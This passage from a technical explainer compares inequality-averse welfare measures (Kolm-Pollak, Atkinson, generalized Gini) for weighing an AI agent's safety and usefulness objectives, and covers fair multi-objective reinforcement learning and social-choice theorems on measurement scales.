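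*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the soft maximum, the mirror image of this measure, with a *temperature* that plays the role of 1/κ. It also shows how to avoid exponentials too large for a computer to store, by subtracting the highest score from every score first and then adding it back to the result. For a soft minimum, one would use the lowest score. This method works because of translation invariance.

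The entries can be objectives, as in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), which smooths a rule that improves the worst of several objectives. They can also be moments in time, as in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020), where an agent must meet a requirement throughout a task. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, 2021) applies exponential weighting to a model's errors on individual examples, either to help the groups the model serves worst or, with the opposite sign, to reduce the influence of outliers. Researchers have also trained language models on the soft minimum of several rewards.

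### κ depends on the unit

The exponent κx has to be a pure number, so the unit of κ is the inverse of the unit of the scores. As Wienand and colleagues note, multiplying the scores by a number means dividing κ by the same number. Failing to do this can reverse a ranking. Dividing P's and Q's scores by 5, so that they run from 0 to 1, gives (0.2, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). At κ = 1, P now ranks higher, by 0.52 to 0.50. Setting κ = 5 restores the original ranking.

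Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, makes the same point with currencies. A curved welfare function designed for dollars also works for incomes in yen, as long as it first converts them to dollars. Looking for a formula that needs no conversion doesn't help much, because of a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that Sakamoto cites. If a ranking stays the same when the unit changes or the same amount is added to every entry, and it also satisfies separability and a few basic axioms, it must follow either the plain sum or a rule that compares the worst-off entries first.

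Horton and colleagues let users choose a parameter ε that has no unit, as in the Atkinson measure, and convert it with κ = αε, where

α = Σxᵢ / Σxᵢ²

For supermarkets in Santa Rosa, California, an ε of −1 became a κ of −0.000693 per meter, or −0.693 per kilometer. But α depends on how far people will travel once the new sites are open, which nobody knows in advance. When the team estimated α from existing polling places in five cities, the actual ε was between −1.56 and −0.55 instead of the intended −2. A second run, using distances from the first solution, came much closer to the target. The error had little effect on the result, since the Kolm-Pollak scores of the two solutions differed by no more than 1 percent. With only two plans to choose from, though, an error of that size in κ could easily change which one is chosen.

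Recalculating α separately for each option would be worse, because it removes the limit on compensation. At ε = 1, a plan that scores 1 on safety and 100 on usefulness would get a κ of about 0.01 and an equivalent of 38.6, far above Q's 2.5.

### Scores that are logarithms

Applying the Kolm-Pollak formula to the logarithms of positive scores gives the Atkinson measure. Since e^(−κ ln x) equals x^(−κ), the result is

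−(1/κ) ln((1/n) Σ xᵢ^(−κ))

This is the logarithm of Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent with 1 − ε = −κ, or ε = 1 + κ. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of options, so the two methods rank them identically. For P at κ = 1, the logarithms are 0 and 1.61 and their Kolm-Pollak equivalent is 0.51. Converting back gives e^0.51, or 1.67, the Atkinson figure for ε = 2. (The Kolm-Pollak equivalent of P's raw scores at κ = 1 also rounds to 1.67, but that is a coincidence.)

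The link also relates the two invariance axioms, because multiplying scores by a number adds a constant to their logarithms. D'Aspremont and Gevers use this fact to turn a theorem about weighted sums into one about weighted products.

Designers need to know which kind of score they have. Language models, for example, often output log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to text. Applying Kolm-Pollak to log-probabilities with even a very small κ is the same as applying Atkinson to the probabilities with ε just above 1, which is already a fairly strong aversion to inequality.

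### Low starting scores

Fleurbaey and Zambrano criticize the Kolm-Pollak family for failing to protect people who start with little. The largest acceptable loss is a fixed amount, so anyone with an income of at most ln(2)/κ can lose all of it. At κ = 1, this threshold is 0.69. If two people start with 0.5 each, taking everything from one is then acceptable once the other's income exceeds about 1.55. A higher κ lowers the threshold but never removes it, whereas an Atkinson measure with ε above 1 always protects some share of a person's income. Kolm-Pollak also protects a smaller share of low incomes than of high ones. At κ = 1, someone starting at 1 can lose 69 percent, while someone starting at 10 can lose only 7 percent.

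They want protection to work the other way, with poorer people keeping a larger share. Their proposal starts from a minimum income c and applies the Atkinson transformation to ln(x/c):

f(x) = (ln(x/c))^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here γ is the inequality aversion parameter, which must be above 1 to protect any income beyond the minimum. At γ = 2, the protected income is the geometric mean of c and the starting income. With c = 1, someone who starts at 4 keeps at least 2 (half), and someone who starts at 100 keeps at least 10 (a tenth).

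This function can reproduce the reversal in Morreau and Weymark's example, which no single value of ε can. With c = 10 and γ = 2, it ranks (40, 70) above (50, 50), by 50.5 to 50, but after everyone's well-being falls by half, it ranks (25, 25) above (20, 35), by 25 to 24.4. Kolm-Pollak can also reverse its ranking, but in the wrong direction. At κ = 0.05, it ranks the equal policy higher before the fall and the unequal one higher after it.

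For an agent, c could represent a danger level on the safety scale, and the function would then protect safety more strongly as the safety score approached c. The designer would have to know where that level is. The function is also undefined for scores below c, so it can't rank an agent's options if all of them have safety scores below that level.

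## The generalized Gini measure

The Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak measures set a score's weight by its size. The generalized Gini measure sets it by rank. We sort the scores from lowest to highest, choose positive weights w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ that add up to one, and give the largest weight to the lowest score:

equally distributed equivalent = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎

Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest score, x₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. If all the scores are equal, the sum equals that score, so it needs no conversion back to the original scale.

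The ordinary Gini weights are (2(n − i) + 1)/n² for the i-th lowest score, or 3/4 and 1/4 when there are two. P comes to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.0 and Q to 2.5, so Q ranks higher. P's inequality index is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3, which is the Gini coefficient that statisticians report for incomes. Each weight is the chance of ending up with that score after picking two entries at random, with replacement, and keeping the lower one. In P, three of the four equally likely picks include the safety score of 1, so the average result is 2.0. Picking three entries instead of two raises the weight on the lower score to 7/8 and lowers P to 1.5.

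P and Q tie when the lowest score has a weight of 0.625. A weighted sum of safety and usefulness also ties them when safety has that weight, but it keeps the weight on safety even if usefulness is lower. The generalized Gini measure applies the weight to whichever score is lower, so P with its two scores swapped also gets 2.0, and Q beats both.

The acceptable leak in the bucket no longer depends on the gap between the scores. With the ordinary weights, a transfer from the higher score to the lower one is worth making if more than a third of it arrives, whether the scores are 4 points apart or 0.04. The best transfer is therefore all or nothing. If 60 percent arrives, the best transfer from P continues until the two scores are equal, at Q, whereas under the Atkinson measure at ε = 0.5 it stopped at 1.5 and 4.17. If only 30 percent arrives, it is best to transfer nothing.

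Because the rate is constant, a large enough gain in usefulness can also make up for any loss of safety. Starting from Q, three points of usefulness make up for each point of safety lost, so (0, 10) and (−2.5, 17.5) both tie with Q. A weight of 0.9 on the lowest score raises the required gain to nine points, but only a weight of one, which makes the measure equal to the minimum, rules out the exchange.

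### Weymark's axioms

The economist John Weymark introduced the family in *Generalized gini inequality indices* (1981). In 1988, the computer scientist Ronald Yager published a broader formula, the *ordered weighted average*, which also weights scores by rank but allows any pattern of weights. Putting all the weight on the highest score, for example, gives the maximum. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) points out that Yager designed it for decisions with several criteria, not for measuring inequality. The ordered weighted average is the generalized Gini when its weights are positive and strictly falling, a case that *End-to-End Learning for Fair Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) calls "Fair OWA". Yager's formula thus suits an agent's objectives, but the reason for making the weights fall comes from Weymark's axioms,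 not from the formula.

*The Measurement of Welfare Change* (Bossert and Dutta, 2018) restates the measure's distinctive axiom, *weak independence of income source*. If the lowest earner gets the least from some new source of income, the next lowest gets at least as much, and so on, then adding that source to two societies doesn't change how they rank. Suppose a bonus adds 1 to safety and 3 to usefulness. P becomes (2, 8) and Q becomes (3.5, 5.5), and Q still leads, 4.0 to 3.5. The ranking can change if the bonus doesn't follow that order. A bonus of 3 for safety and 1 for usefulness gives (4, 6) for P and (5.5, 3.5) for Q, and P now leads, 4.5 to 4.0, because the bonus narrowed the gap between P's scores and widened the gap between Q's.

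Bossert and Dutta give a short proof that this axiom leads to a weighted sum if scaling two lists by the same factor doesn't change how they compare. If the sorted lists (1, 5) and (2, 2) tie, for example, then so do their halves, (0.5, 2.5) and (1, 1). Adding (0.5, 2.5) to both halves gives (1, 5) and (1.5, 3.5), which also tie by the axiom. The same argument shows that every point on the straight line between two tied lists ties with them. A ranking that rises with every score and whose ties form straight lines must follow a weighted sum, as long as the order of the scores stays the same. The strict Pigou-Dalton principle then makes the weights fall with rank, and anonymity extends the formula to lists in any order.

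### The Lorenz curve

The heights of the *generalized Lorenz curve* are the lowest score, the sum of the two lowest, the sum of the three lowest, and so on. For P they are 1 and 6, and for Q they are 2.5 and 5. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) describes the generalized Gini as a weighted sum of these heights. With two entries the weights are w₁ − w₂ and w₂, so P gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 6, which is again 2.0.

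If one list's curve lies above another's, every welfare function that rises with the scores, treats entries alike and satisfies the strict Pigou-Dalton principle ranks the first list higher. Bossert and Dutta credit this result to Shorrocks and Kakwani. The list (2, 4) has heights of 2 and 6, so it is better than P under the Atkinson, Kolm-Pollak and generalized Gini measures for any parameters that give some aversion to inequality. The curves of P and Q cross, which is why their ranking depends on the measure.

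Bossert and Dutta extend the comparison to improvements. Suppose training moves one agent from (1, 5) to (3, 5) and another from (4, 6) to (4, 8). The first change adds 2 to both heights of the agent's curve, while the second adds 0 and 2, so the first is the larger improvement under every generalized Gini. The Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak measures have no such general test, because under them the value of a gain depends on the starting levels.

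### The worst weighted sum

The generalized Gini is the lowest weighted sum across all the ways of assigning a fixed set of weights to the entries. For P, putting the 3/4 weight on safety gives 2.0 and putting it on usefulness gives 4.0. These are the only two assignments, so P's generalized Gini is 2.0.

To prove this in general, take any assignment in which a lower score a has a smaller weight u than the weight v of a higher score b. Swapping the weights changes the sum by

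(va + ub) − (ua + vb) = (v − u)(a − b)

This is negative because v is larger than u and a is smaller than b, so every such swap lowers the sum. We can keep swapping until the largest weight is on the lowest score, the second largest on the second lowest, and so on. The sum under that assignment is the generalized Gini, and no other assignment gives a lower one. A designer who doesn't know which objective deserves which weight can therefore read the measure as the worst case over all possible assignments.

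### What rank weights gain and lose

Adding a number to every score adds the same number to the equivalent, and multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the equivalent by that number. The ranking is therefore translation invariant and scale invariant. The measure can handle negative scores, and its weights have no unit to convert. For example, the raw scores (−1, 3) and (0.5, 0.5) have equivalents of 0 and 0.5, and the second stays ahead by 0.5 whatever constant we add to all the scores. The theorem of Deschamps and Gevers, which would leave only the plain sum or a worst-off-first rule, does not apply because the generalized Gini is not separable.

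It also suits linear programming, the standard method for maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. One could write a constraint for each assignment of the weights, but 16 objectives have about 21 trillion assignments. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* uses the Lorenz heights instead. The sum of the k lowest scores is the highest value that

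kt − Σ max(t − xᵢ, 0)

can reach as t varies. For P with k = 2, setting t = 5 gives 10 − 4 = 6. Computing all the heights this way takes only 272 extra variables for 16 objectives. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also use linear programming to find an agent's best policy when they know exactly how its environment works.

The loss of separability can change an agent's choices. With the rank weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, Q beats P when both have a speed of 0, but P beats Q when both have a speed of 10. A low speed gets the largest weight, leaving weights of 2 and 1 for the other two scores. When speed is high it gets the smallest weight, and the other two get 3 and 2, so the low safety score counts for less relative to the other score. The preference switches at a speed of 4.5. A faster computer that speeds up both plans equally could therefore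 make the agent choose the less safe one. For the same reason, a designer can't drop an objective just because all the options tie on it.

The measure also has kinks where ranks change. In P, each extra point of safety raises the measure by 0.75 until safety reaches 5, and by 0.25 after that. At Q, losing a point on either objective lowers the measure by 0.75, but gaining one raises it by 0.25. When two scores are close, small measurement errors can swap their weights from one training step to the next, whereas the Kolm-Pollak weights would change gradually.

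### Training an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more of them. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, adapted two kinds of algorithm to the generalized Gini. Their policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly:

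1. Run the current policy and record a separate reward for each objective or stakeholder.
2. Estimate the expected total of each reward.
3. Sort the totals and assign the largest weight to the lowest.
4. For each reward, work out which small change to the policy would raise its total fastest.
5. Combine these changes using the weights from step 3, update the policy, and start again.

If the totals were those of P, the change that helps safety would count three times as much as the one that helps usefulness.

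The other kind, a deep Q-network, normally predicts one number for each action, the total reward that will follow, but the adapted network predicts a list of totals, one for each objective. For each recorded step, the algorithm adds the rewards received to the discounted prediction for every possible next action, and picks the action whose combined list has the highest generalized Gini. It then trains the network to predict that list. Predicting only the Gini value wouldn't work, because the algorithm builds its predictions by adding later rewards to earlier ones, and the Gini value of a sum generally isn't the sum of the Gini values. With the ordinary weights, (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have a value of 2.5, but their sum, (10, 10), has a value of 10.

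An agent that considers only future rewards can make the wrong choice. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that has already collected (10, 0) and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the lower reward and 0.2 on the higher, the first option scores 2 and the second scores 5. But when past rewards are included, the first option gives (10, 10), which scores 10, and the second gives (15, 5), which scores 7. Standard methods that work backward from the end of a task assume this kind of conflict never arises.

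The 2020 experiments covered two species in a conservation model, four roads at a traffic light, and 16 computers sharing a network. Each weight was half the one before. In all three tests, the Gini-trained agents had higher Gini scores and less variation across species, roads or computers than agents trained with the same algorithms to maximize the average. Their averages were lower, though only slightly at the traffic light.

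Mandal and Gan bound the *regret* of such training, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy while learning. Their bound for the generalized Gini does not grow with the number of stakeholders, n, but the one for Nash welfare grows exponentially. Much of the difference arises because they define Nash welfare as the plain product of n totals, each of which can be as large as the episode length H. Nash welfare can therefore reach Hⁿ, while a generalized Gini can't exceed H. Dividing each bound by the maximum of its measure leaves only a factor of n between them. Nash welfare is also the only measure that satisfies all four of their axioms. Every generalized Gini violates the axiom that only the ratios between a stakeholder's totals matter.

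### One network for many weights

The 2020 agents each learned one policy for one list of weights. Siddique, Li and Cao instead train a single network that takes the weights as an input, so that users can choose them later. They start from Envelope, an algorithm that does this for weighted sums, and draw random weights during training so that the network learns to respond to them. Their algorithm F-MDQ replaces Envelope's weighted sum with the generalized Gini. FN-MDQ also gives the network the rewards collected so far, and FNS-MDQ adds random choice among actions.

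They tested these on the same two species, on a five-by-five grid where an agent gathers gold, gems and stones, and on an online shop advertising seven products. They ran each method five times and compared it with Envelope and two other algorithms, GPI-LS and PCN. The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three tests. The comparison also included *hypervolume*, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a method's policies cover, starting from a worst-case point:

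| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Gathering (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 ± 0.14 | 11.69 ± 0.90 | 10.17 ± 0.22 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 10.44 ± 0.86 |
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

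Replacing the weighted sum with the Gini measure made hypervolume slightly worse in every test. The improvements came when the record of past rewards and the random choice were added. FNS-MDQ's lead over the best rival is clearly larger than the spread between runs only in the gathering test. In that test, PCN and GPI-LS gathered the three resources fairly evenly but collected little, while FNS-MDQ gathered them less evenly but had the best Gini score because it collected more.

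Siddique, Li and Cao argue that there is always a policy that is best for both some weighted sum and the Gini. This fails if the agent has to pick P, its mirror image or Q outright, because the Gini selects Q and no weighted sum does. It holds if the agent can randomize. A coin flip between P and its mirror image gives (3, 3) on average, which beats Q if one averages before applying the measure. Memory is also less essential than the example with (10, 0) suggests. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer had proved that some randomized policy without memory is always among the best. An agent that always reaches that choice with (10, 0) could learn to take (0, 10) there. The record of past rewards helps because the training rule otherwise accounts only for future rewards.

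Because the weights depend on rank, a user can decide how strongly to favor the lowest objective but not which objective matters most. *Weighted Fairness in Multi-User Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (2026) uses a variant that allows both, for customers of unequal importance who share a satellite. The variant sorts the scores from lowest to highest, keeps a running total p of their importance, and applies a curve to p that rises from 0 to 1. Each score's weight is the amount the curve rises when that score's importance is added to p. The curve 1 − (1 − p)² gives the ordinary Gini weights when all scores are equally important. If safety has 0.7 of the importance, its weight is 0.91 when it is the lower score and 0.49 when it is the higher one. The measure is then 1.36 for P, 2.5 for Q, and 2.96 for P's mirror image.

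### Aversion that changes with welfare

Halving every score never changes a generalized Gini ranking. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject this property for medical emergencies. Hospitals often give priority to the worst-off patients in normal times, but under crisis guidelines they are supposed to save as many lives as possible. The proposed measure is again the lowest weighted sum over a set of weights, but the set grows as welfare rises. The measure equals the mean when the set contains only equal weights and the minimum when it contains all possible weights.

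The difficulty is that welfare depends on the weights and the weights depend on welfare. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 0.1 and 0.5, and the only ventilator would double either one's chance. A hospital uses the mean in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and the minimum otherwise. If it uses the mean, it treats the stronger patient and welfare is 0.55, so there is no crisis. If it uses the minimum, it treats the weaker patient and welfare is 0.2, so there is one. Echenique and colleagues avoid this contradiction by changing the weights gradually and requiring the level of welfare that sets the weights to equal the level they produce. In their simplest version, with scores between 0 and 1, welfare v satisfies

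v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum

which gives v = mean/(1 + mean − minimum). For two objectives, this is a generalized Gini whose weight on the lower score is (1 + v)/2. Scaling P and Q down reverses their order:

| Scores divided by | P | Q | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.429 | 0.500 | Q |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.250 | tie |
| 20 | 0.136 | 0.125 | P |

For a whole population with the same survival chances, if there are ventilators for half the patients, the formula favors treating the weaker patients first when they make up less than about 19 percent of all patients. If there are ventilators for only a quarter, the threshold drops to about 16 percent.

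An agent whose safety scale has a danger level needs the opposite. Echenique and colleagues cover this case with a set of weights that shrinks as welfare rises. Like Fleurbaey and Zambrano's function, this version can reproduce the reversal in Morreau and Weymark's example.

In their most extreme example, the measure is the lowest score until that score passes a threshold, and the mean after that. If the threshold is 2, (2, 8) is worth 2 and (2.1, 7.9) is worth 5, so a tiny error in measuring safety could change the agent's choice. Past the threshold, safety gets no extra weight, so (2.1, 20) beats (10, 10).

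## What happens when an objective is measured in other units

So far we have compared P's safety score of 1 with its usefulness score of 5 as if both were measured in the same unit. In practice, safety might be measured in days between accidents and usefulness in tasks finished per hour. Switching to weeks and tasks per day wouldn't change anything the agent does, so the choice between P and Q should stay the same, but under most aggregators it can change.

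### Scales and comparability

On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the numbers matters. Morreau and Weymark give the example of surveys in which people rate their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor. Researchers commonly code the answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be equally valid. If we grade plans with the same five words, a plan that is poor on safety and excellent on usefulness gets P's scores, (1, 5), and a plan that is good on both gets (3, 3). The second plan ranks higher under the geometric mean (3 against 2.24) and the ordinary Gini (3 against 2.0). Coding "excellent" as 10 reverses both rankings, because the first plan then gets 3.16 and 3.25 while the second still gets 3.

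On an *interval scale*, such as degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. On a *ratio scale*, such as mass or waiting time, zero means none of the quantity, and only the unit is arbitrary.

*Extensive measurement in social choice*, by the philosopher Jacob Nebel, describes the standard way to construct a ratio scale, which is to find a way of combining things so that their amounts add up, as lengths do when someone lays rods end to end. Waiting time can be combined this way, since two tasks done one after the other take the sum of their times. It is much less clear what it would mean to combine two harmlessness ratings, and Nebel leaves open whether even human well-being can be combined this way. One of the conditions is also stronger than it looks, because it requires that enough copies of any advantage, however slight,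 outweigh any fixed difference.

Objectives with the same type of scale aren't necessarily comparable. Waiting time and money both have ratio scales, but the scales don't determine how many dollars a minute is worth. Scores on two objectives may be comparable in their levels (safety is lower than usefulness), differences (a point of safety matters as much as a point of usefulness) or ratios (safety is a fifth of usefulness).

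Economists express each assumption as the set of changes to the scores that preserve every meaningful comparison, and they require the ranking to stay the same under those changes. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) sets out the main cases. If only levels are comparable, for example, applying the same increasing function to every score must not change the ranking.

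### Which changes reverse a ranking

The table shows which changes always leave a measure's ranking intact. All multipliers are positive, κ stays fixed, and the Atkinson rows apply to positive scores.

| Measure | Add one number to all scores | Multiply all scores by one number | Add a separate number for each objective | Multiply each objective by its own number | Apply one increasing function to all scores |
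|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Geometric mean (ε = 1) | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Atkinson, other ε above 0 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kolm-Pollak | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Generalized Gini | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Minimum | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Here is what some of these changes do to P and Q. Each cell names the higher-ranked plan and gives P's value first.

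| Change | Mean | Geometric mean | Atkinson, ε = 2 | Kolm-Pollak, κ = 1 | Ordinary Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P (3, 2.5) | Q (2.24, 2.5) | Q (1.67, 2.5) | Q (1.67, 2.5) | Q (2, 2.5) |
| All scores + 10 | P (13, 12.5) | P (12.85, 12.5) | P (12.69, 12.5) | Q (11.67, 12.5) | Q (12, 12.5) |
| All scores × 0.1 | P (0.3, 0.25) | Q (0.22, 0.25) | Q (0.17, 0.25) | P (0.28, 0.25) | Q (0.2, 0.25) |
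| Safety × 10 | Q (7.5, 13.75) | Q (7.07, 7.91) | P (6.67, 4.55) | P (5.69, 3.19) | Q (6.25, 8.13) |
| Safety × 0.1 | P (2.55, 1.38) | Q (0.71, 0.79) | Q (0.20, 0.45) | Q (0.79, 0.84) | P (1.33, 0.81) |

Adding 10 to both scores turns P from (1, 5) into (11, 15). The new scores are much closer in ratio, so their geometric mean is closer to their ordinary mean, and P has the higher ordinary mean. Multiplying every score by 0.1 shrinks P's gap from 4 points to 0.4, which affects the Kolm-Pollak measure because it depends on the gap in points.

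Changing the unit of safety alone reverses every column except the geometric mean in at least one direction. The Atkinson family shows why. Each score enters the sum as x^(1−ε), so multiplying safety by 10 multiplies its term by 10^(1−ε), which amounts to changing its weight. The weight becomes ten times as large at ε = 0 and a tenth as large at ε = 2. A designer who switches to a smaller unit of safety, and so gets bigger numbers, therefore gives safety more weight if ε is below 1 and less if it is above 1. At ε = 1 the factor is exactly 1. (The sum then consists of logarithms, and the change adds the same constant to every option.)

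Under the Gini measure, changing the units affects both the size of the gains and the rank weights. When we multiply safety by 0.1, it is the lower score in both plans and keeps its weight of 3/4, but Q's lead on safety shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.15. P's lead on usefulness stays at 2.5 points.

Moving the zero point of one objective can do even more damage. If we add 4 to safety alone, P becomes (5, 5) and Q becomes (6.5, 2.5). P is now the balanced plan and has the higher mean and minimum, so it ranks above Q under every Atkinson, Kolm-Pollak and generalized Gini measure. Calling one plan more equal than another makes sense only if levels are comparable between objectives.

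### Sums, products and leximin

A set of theorems determines which rankings remain possible under each assumption about comparability. They all assume that the ranking of two options depends only on those options' scores, not on their other features or on which other options are available.

**Comparable differences.** When a point means the same on every objective but each zero is arbitrary, the weak Pareto axiom and anonymity leave only the plain sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers give a short proof that they credit to John Milnor. We can use it to show that P must tie with (3, 3), which has the same total. Since the zeros are arbitrary, we may subtract 1 from the first score in both lists and 3 from the second, which leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0). These differ only in order, so they tie by anonymity, and so do the original lists. Q is lower than (3, 3) on both scores, so P must beat Q. The same procedure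 works for any two lists with equal totals. If we replace anonymity with continuity, we get a weighted sum. Neither kind of sum is averse to inequality, because we can't tell which objective has the lower score when the zeros are arbitrary.

**Separate units.** Now let every objective have a real zero and only positive scores, but its own unit. Taking logarithms, as before, turns the theorem about weighted sums into one about products. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, show that a continuous ranking that satisfies the strong Pareto axiom must follow a product of powers,

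x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × … × xₙ^aₙ

with positive exponents. Adding anonymity makes the exponents equal, which gives the geometric mean's ranking, or Nash welfare. Unequal exponents, which can give safety priority, don't need converting when a unit changes. But if scores of zero are possible, no continuous ranking satisfies both the strong Pareto axiom and independence from separate units. A product ties all lists that contain a zero.

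**Comparable levels.** If only levels are comparable, the remaining rule is *leximin*, which compares the lowest scores first and, if they tie, the next lowest, and so on. The theorem requires at least three entries, anonymity, the strong Pareto axiom, separability and a mild condition called minimal equity, which requires at least one case in which a gain for a lower score makes up for a loss to a higher one. Minimal equity rules out the opposite rule, which compares the highest scores first. Leximin isn't continuous, since a tiny change in the lowest score can override everything else. Blackorby and Bossert also show that requiring continuity, along with anonymity and the weak Pareto axiom, leaves only rules that judge every list by the score at one fixed rank, such as the lowest or the second lowest.

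If levels and differences are both comparable, separability leads to a choice between sums and worst-first rules, as Deschamps and Gevers found. Requiring separability only for lists whose scores are already in rank order allows the generalized Gini. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that, with three or more entries, this weaker axiom leaves only the generalized Gini if the ranking is also continuous and satisfies anonymity, the strong Pareto axiom and the Pigou-Dalton principle.

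They also describe a family that needs neither separability nor anonymity. It ranks lists by the lowest weighted sum each can get from a fixed set of weights. This could suit a designer who wants to protect safety. If safety's weight can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, P gets 1.8, Q gets 2.5 and P's mirror image gets 3. Its axioms are continuity, weak Pareto and *convexity*, which requires a mixture of two lists to be at least as good as the worse of them.

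**No comparability.** If nothing about the scores is comparable between objectives, even anonymity and weak Pareto conflict. With safety listed first and usefulness second, anonymity makes (1, 5) tie with (5, 1). We may relabel safety so that 1 becomes 2 and 5 stays the same, and usefulness so that 5 becomes 10 and 1 stays the same. Relabeling can't change the ranking, so (2, 10) ties with (5, 1) and therefore with (1, 5). But weak Pareto ranks (2, 10) above (1, 5) because it is higher on both scores.

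Dropping anonymity leads to economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. In the version Blackorby and Bossert state, the weak Pareto axiom and continuity allow only *dictatorship*, in which one entry determines the whole ranking. An agent would have to rank plans by safety alone or usefulness alone. Without continuity, that entry still decides whenever two plans differ in it, but other entries may break ties.

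A ranking of two options can use only the order of their scores on each objective, even if we know the size of the differences within each objective. Two options give only two scores per objective, and by changing the unit and the zero we can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order.

### When scores can be negative

Most of the axiomatic support for these measures assumes that all scores are positive. Blackorby and Donaldson dropped that restriction and studied lists whose entries all share either a unit or a zero point. Blackorby and Bossert state the results for three or more entries, assuming anonymity, continuity, separability and the strong Pareto axiom.

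If adding the same number to every score must not change the ranking, the measure must again be either the plain sum or Kolm-Pollak. This assumes the Pigou-Dalton principle, which rules out negative values of κ.

If multiplying all the scores by one positive number must leave the ranking unchanged, the result is a family called *global means*. They add up transformed scores, where

- a score x of zero or more becomes x^r,
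- a negative score x becomes −β(−x)^r,

and r and β are positive. Above zero this is Atkinson's formula with r = 1 − ε, so an r below 1 favors equality. Below zero it does the reverse. With r = 0.5 and β = 1, the unequal list (−1, −5) gets −3.24 and the equal list (−3, −3) gets −3.46, so evening out the scores makes things worse. An r above 1 favors equality below zero but inequality above it.

Only r = 1 avoids this problem. The rule is then a sum in which points below zero count β times as much as points above it. With β = 2, the earlier lists (−1, 3) and (0.5, 0.5) tie at 1, and with a higher β the second ranks higher. But P still ranks above Q for any β, because all their scores are positive. The rule satisfies the weak Pigou-Dalton principle when β is at least 1, but no global mean satisfies the strict version.

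Separate units and negative scores together are worse still. Weymark and Tsui prove that the weak Pareto axiom and continuity then lead to dictatorship, even though every objective has a real zero. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof, and its main step is easy to follow with two objectives:

1. Rescaling can turn any list with positive safety and negative usefulness into any other such list, without moving (0, 0). They must therefore all be better than (0, 0) or all worse. The same holds for lists with negative safety and positive usefulness.
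2. Suppose both kinds are worse. Then, by weak Pareto, (0, −1) is worse than (0, 0) too, and so is every list with one zero and one negative score.
3. By continuity, some list (−δ, 0) close to zero is better than (0, −1), and some list (0, −ε), even closer to zero, is better than (−δ, 0). Here δ and ε are just small positive numbers.
4. Multiplying usefulness by ε turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) alone. So (−δ, 0) must also be better than (0, −ε), which contradicts step 3.

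At least one kind of mixed list must therefore be better than (0, 0). If it is the kind with positive safety and negative usefulness, every such list is better than (0, 0), however small the safety score and however negative the usefulness score. The rest of the proof shows that the safety score also determines all other comparisons.

### Nebel's objection

The theorems rely on the inference that, because units are arbitrary, the ranking must stay the same whenever the numbers change as they would under a new unit. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that this inference is invalid because, as Sen warned, halved numbers can also describe lives that really are half as good.

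Nebel defines rankings directly on amounts of well-being rather than on numbers, whereas Morreau and Weymark keep the numbers and attach a scale to them. The Kolm-Pollak measure then uses e^(−x/λ), where λ is itself an amount of well-being and plays the role of 1/κ. The ratio x/λ is the same in every unit, so the rule requires only a ratio scale. Yet it violates scale invariance. Suppose everyone is at λ in one outcome, while in another half the people are at λ/2 and half at 2λ. The first outcome is better, but if all these amounts really fall by half, the second is better. Nebel compares λ to the constant in a law of exponential decay. A radioactive substance has a definite half-life, but this does not imply that time has a natural unit.

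On this view, the Kolm-Pollak reversal in the table could be a mistake or a judgment. If only the unit changed, it is a mistake, because κ should have risen from 1 to 10, which would have kept Q ahead. If both plans really became ten times worse on both objectives, the reversal reflects a judgment that inequality matters less when all scores are low. Fleurbaey and Zambrano disagree with that judgment, but measurement theory doesn't rule it out.

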